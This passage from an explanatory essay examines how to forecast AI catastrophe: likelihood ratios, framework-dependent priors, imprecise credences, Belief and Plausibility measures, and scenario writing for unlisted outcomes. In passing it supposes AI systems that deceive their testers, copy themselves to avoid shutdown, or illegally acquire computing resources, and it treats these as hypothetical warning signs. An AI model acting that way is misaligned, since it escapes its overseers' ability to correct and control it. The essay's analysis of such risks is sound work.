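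Similarly, in the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI illustrates this with two forecasters. Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away, largely because they disagree about what benchmarks measure.

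A short-run result therefore tests only the part of a forecast that affected how likely that result was. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration. Since the first group were experts and the second mostly superforecasters, she might apply the ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favour of experts from the tournament's AI questions. That would raise the concerned group's weight to 0.71 and her estimate from 10.1% to 14.3%. This update is justified only to the extent that the same view of AI underlies both the forecast of fast progress and the forecast of catastrophe. If someone could easily expect one without the other, she should update her probability of fast growth and leave the conditional probability of catastrophe unchanged.

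Rare dangers are especially hard to test by waiting. Suppose one forecaster says that a certain disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and another says it is impossible. If the first is right, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without the disaster, and the second forecaster will then have the better score. Yet ten years without the disaster favour the second forecaster by only 1 / 0.98^10, or 1.22 to 1. Something similar happened in the tournament, where a simple rule of predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

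Some long-run questions have no objective answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, forecasts the probability that most panelists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Their agreement would resolve the question, but it depends on future opinion as well as future technology. Such questions are also easy to misreport. In the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter thanks the institute for correcting an error about another question that relied on the panelists' views.

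Conditional forecasts can be partly checked. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists judged some dangers up to 2050 separately under particular scenarios of AI progress. Forecasters will be able to tell fairly soon which scenario is occurring, even if the dangers remain uncertain for decades.

### When rival theories predict the same present

A 2026 online essay makes a general argument from this difficulty. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers agree about how orbits work and each new observation narrows the range of possible paths. According to the essay, probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes, including AI catastrophes, are not canonical.

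Two theories can predict everything observed so far equally well, even if AI development ends in disaster in one and institutions keep it safe in the other. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, and the evidence doesn't change the prior odds. One formal approach bases those odds on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses each theory, with each extra bit halving the theory's prior. But the length depends on the programming language. The essay compares a worldview to such a language, because each worldview makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated.

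Suppose, with invented numbers, that theories of disaster are five bits shorter than theories of safety in one framework and five bits longer in the other. The prior odds of the disaster theories against the safety theories are then 32 to 1 in the first framework and 1 to 32 in the second. If the disaster theories give a catastrophe a probability of 0.9 and the safety theories give it 0.05, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.87 in the first framework and 0.08 in the second. Averaging over many theories within a framework doesn't solve the problem, because the framework sets the weights.

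The essay doesn't claim that every number is equally good. The length of the programs that translate between two frameworks' languages limits how far apart the frameworks can be. But nobody has written such programs for real worldviews, so in practice we can't calculate the limit.

More evidence might still not bring people closer to agreement if they interpret it in opposite ways. When an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one reader may see a dangerous capability and another a way to make software safer. Suppose the two frameworks are ten bits apart, as above, and each piece of news moves them half a bit closer together or further apart. If one piece in ten moves them apart, agreement takes about 10 / (0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1)) = 25 pieces on average. If 45% of pieces move them apart, agreement takes about 200, and if most do, the gap tends to grow.

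A separate objection in the essay applies to events such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential". However long people observe or simulate a future, recovery might come later, so no test that stops after a finite time can classify every case correctly. The control question in the five-factor example avoids this problem because it has a deadline.

A commenter objects to the main argument with another example. If intelligent aliens whose planet had never suffered a meteor strike saw an object the size of the Moon approaching, they could work out from physics what would happen. The commenter argues that people likewise know an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could use this knowledge to settle the question of AI catastrophe from any starting prior. People who disagree about AI catastrophe do in fact argue about how algorithms, economies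 and politics work.

The author accepts the meteor example but replies that the aliens agree about the mechanism, whereas people disagree about it in the case of AI. Even a large amount of data can't show which theory is right if both fit all of it equally well, and unlimited computing power can't supply the missing observations.

This reply is correct if the theories predict the present equally well, but the author mostly assumes that they do. A theory that can accommodate any result after the fact usually gave each result less probability beforehand. Suppose one theory gave a 0.8 chance that current training methods would produce systems that sometimes deceive their testers, while a more flexible theory gave 0.5. Both can explain such deception once it appears, but observing it still favors the first theory by a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The 2022 forecasters differed by factors of two to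 four on the AI results above. Enough evidence like this would overcome even the ten-bit gap, since 38 independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each multiply to about 1,000 to 1.

The commenter is right that ordinary knowledge can help distinguish between theories, and the author is right that it may do so slowly. Progress on benchmarks helps us distinguish quite well between theories about the speed of AI development, but much less between theories about what very capable systems will do when people can no longer correct them. Many of the largest disagreements are about what those systems will do.

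The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on which way each sign should move their estimates. Agreeing on the direction of an update doesn't guarantee that the estimates will converge, as the invented crux in the adversarial collaboration shows. The crux is whether testers find a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and either result would move both forecasters in the same direction. The concerned forecaster's odds start at about 210 times the sceptic's, and the ratio would fall to about 55 if testers found such a system but grow to about 260 if they didn't.

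### Ranges, belief and plausibility

A forecaster who doesn't trust any one probability can give a range instead, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. In the standard version, she holds a set of probability distributions and updates each one on new evidence.

Evidence can widen such a range. Suppose hers runs from 1% to 50%, and she learns something ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Her range becomes 9% to 91%. A second piece of evidence of the same strength moves it to 50% to 99%. If she tries to express complete ignorance by including every value strictly between 0 and 1, she can never learn anything from such evidence, because her range will still include all those values after each update.

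Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a different method. He separates randomness, such as which side of a die lands on top, from ignorance, such as what is written on the sides. Imagine a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

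| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a star? | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3 |
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | Only one of six sides definitely has one | 1/6 |
| How plausible is a star? | Four of six sides could have one | 4/6 |

Lohn calls the answer to the second question Belief and the answer to the third Plausibility. Both come from three numbers that add up to 1. These are the support for the outcome (C), the support against it (N) and the remaining ignorance (I), which for the die are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

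Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The advantage of this approach is that it distinguishes states of knowledge that a single probability would not. An expert who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.25 might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or she might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and almost complete ignorance. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn also shows that two people could give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 and have the same Belief of 0.0005. They would disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much is unknown. He therefore suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

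The questions are useful, but the arithmetic for combining the answers is less reliable. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% confidence to a catastrophe. If each expert's remaining weight represents ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and its Plausibility is 1 because nothing counts against it. If the remaining weight is instead confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the other weights, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

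The same two statements have produced Beliefs from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on how the analyst interprets and combines them. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. He mainly claims that these numbers communicate risk better, not that they are more accurate.

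### Outcomes nobody has listed

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that, unlike someone rolling a die, analysts of the most advanced AI don't know all the possible outcomes. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts can estimate frequencies for the first group and make guesses about the second, but they can't assign a probability to an event they can't describe.

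They propose moving events out of the last group by writing detailed scenarios. They take the idea from an American programme for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, though no such attack had ever happened. In their version, one team writes a similarly detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. The process then repeats with a new story.

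An analyst who looks only at past events can underestimate the expected cost of future catastrophes. Suppose one imagined catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, for an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If an analyst who writes no scenarios has a 30% chance of noticing this danger anyway, she will underestimate the expected yearly cost by $0.7 billion on average.

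Estimates for imagined events can't be checked against actual losses, and experiments on unpacking suggest that a vivid description makes an event seem more likely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which may help, but the underwriters still have to read the writers' descriptions. The total also leaves out events no one has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is left.

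A forecaster who includes "something else" among her answers shouldn't give it a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Suppose she gives it 5%, and then observes something that each of her listed theories gave a probability of only 0.02. If she guesses that it had a probability of 0.2 under "something else", the answer rises to

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 34%

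The weak point is the 0.2, which she has to invent because a theory that nobody has stated doesn't predict anything. The result is best treated as a warning that her list is probably incomplete, not as a measurement of how incomplete it is.

### Whether a decision still needs weights

Bayesians usually reply to all these alternatives that people have to act, and that when the best action depends on how likely something is, choosing one amounts to weighting the possibilities. On this view, a person who reports only a range of probabilities still reveals a number when she decides.

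Suppose a ticket pays $6 if the next roll is a star. With between one and four stars on the die, the ticket is worth between $1 and $4. She should buy it at $0.50 and refuse it at $5, and neither decision requires an exact probability. But the range doesn't settle whether she should buy it at $2. If she buys because she thinks the ticket is worth the price, she is treating a star as at least 1/3 likely. If she refuses because she thinks it isn't, she is treating a star as at most 1/3 likely.

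She might follow a cautious rule and buy a ticket only if it is worth its price however many stars there are. Suppose someone offers her the star ticket for $1.50 and later offers her, for $2.50, a ticket that pays $6 on a blank. The star ticket might be worth only $1 and the blank ticket only $2, so she refuses both, even though together they cost $4 and would have paid $6 whatever happened. Someone with a single credence would have bought at least one, because the values that person gives the two tickets must add up to $6. A defender of ranges can answer that she should consider the offers together. That is easy with two tickets but harder for governments, which make decisions about AI one at a time, over years, and through different departments.

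The Bayesian reply therefore succeeds against someone who uses a range as a complete guide to action, but it doesn't show that the weights are well founded. Someone who needs a probability for the star can reach 1/3 by assuming that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones. If she gives each hidden side an even chance of a star, she gets (1 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.42, and with Laplace's rule she gets (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.37. All three answers are coherent, and the visible sides give her no reason to prefer one. A Bayesian can still express her ignorance by giving probabilities to the different numbers of stars, and she can then calculate how much it would be worth to look at another side.

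When many people must share a decision, the range shows where their disagreement matters. Under the two frameworks that gave a catastrophe probabilities of 0.08 and 0.87, a precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking in both cases if it costs 3% of the loss, and in neither if it costs 95%. If it costs 30%, people who use different frameworks will reach opposite decisions, and whoever decides has to give the frameworks weights.
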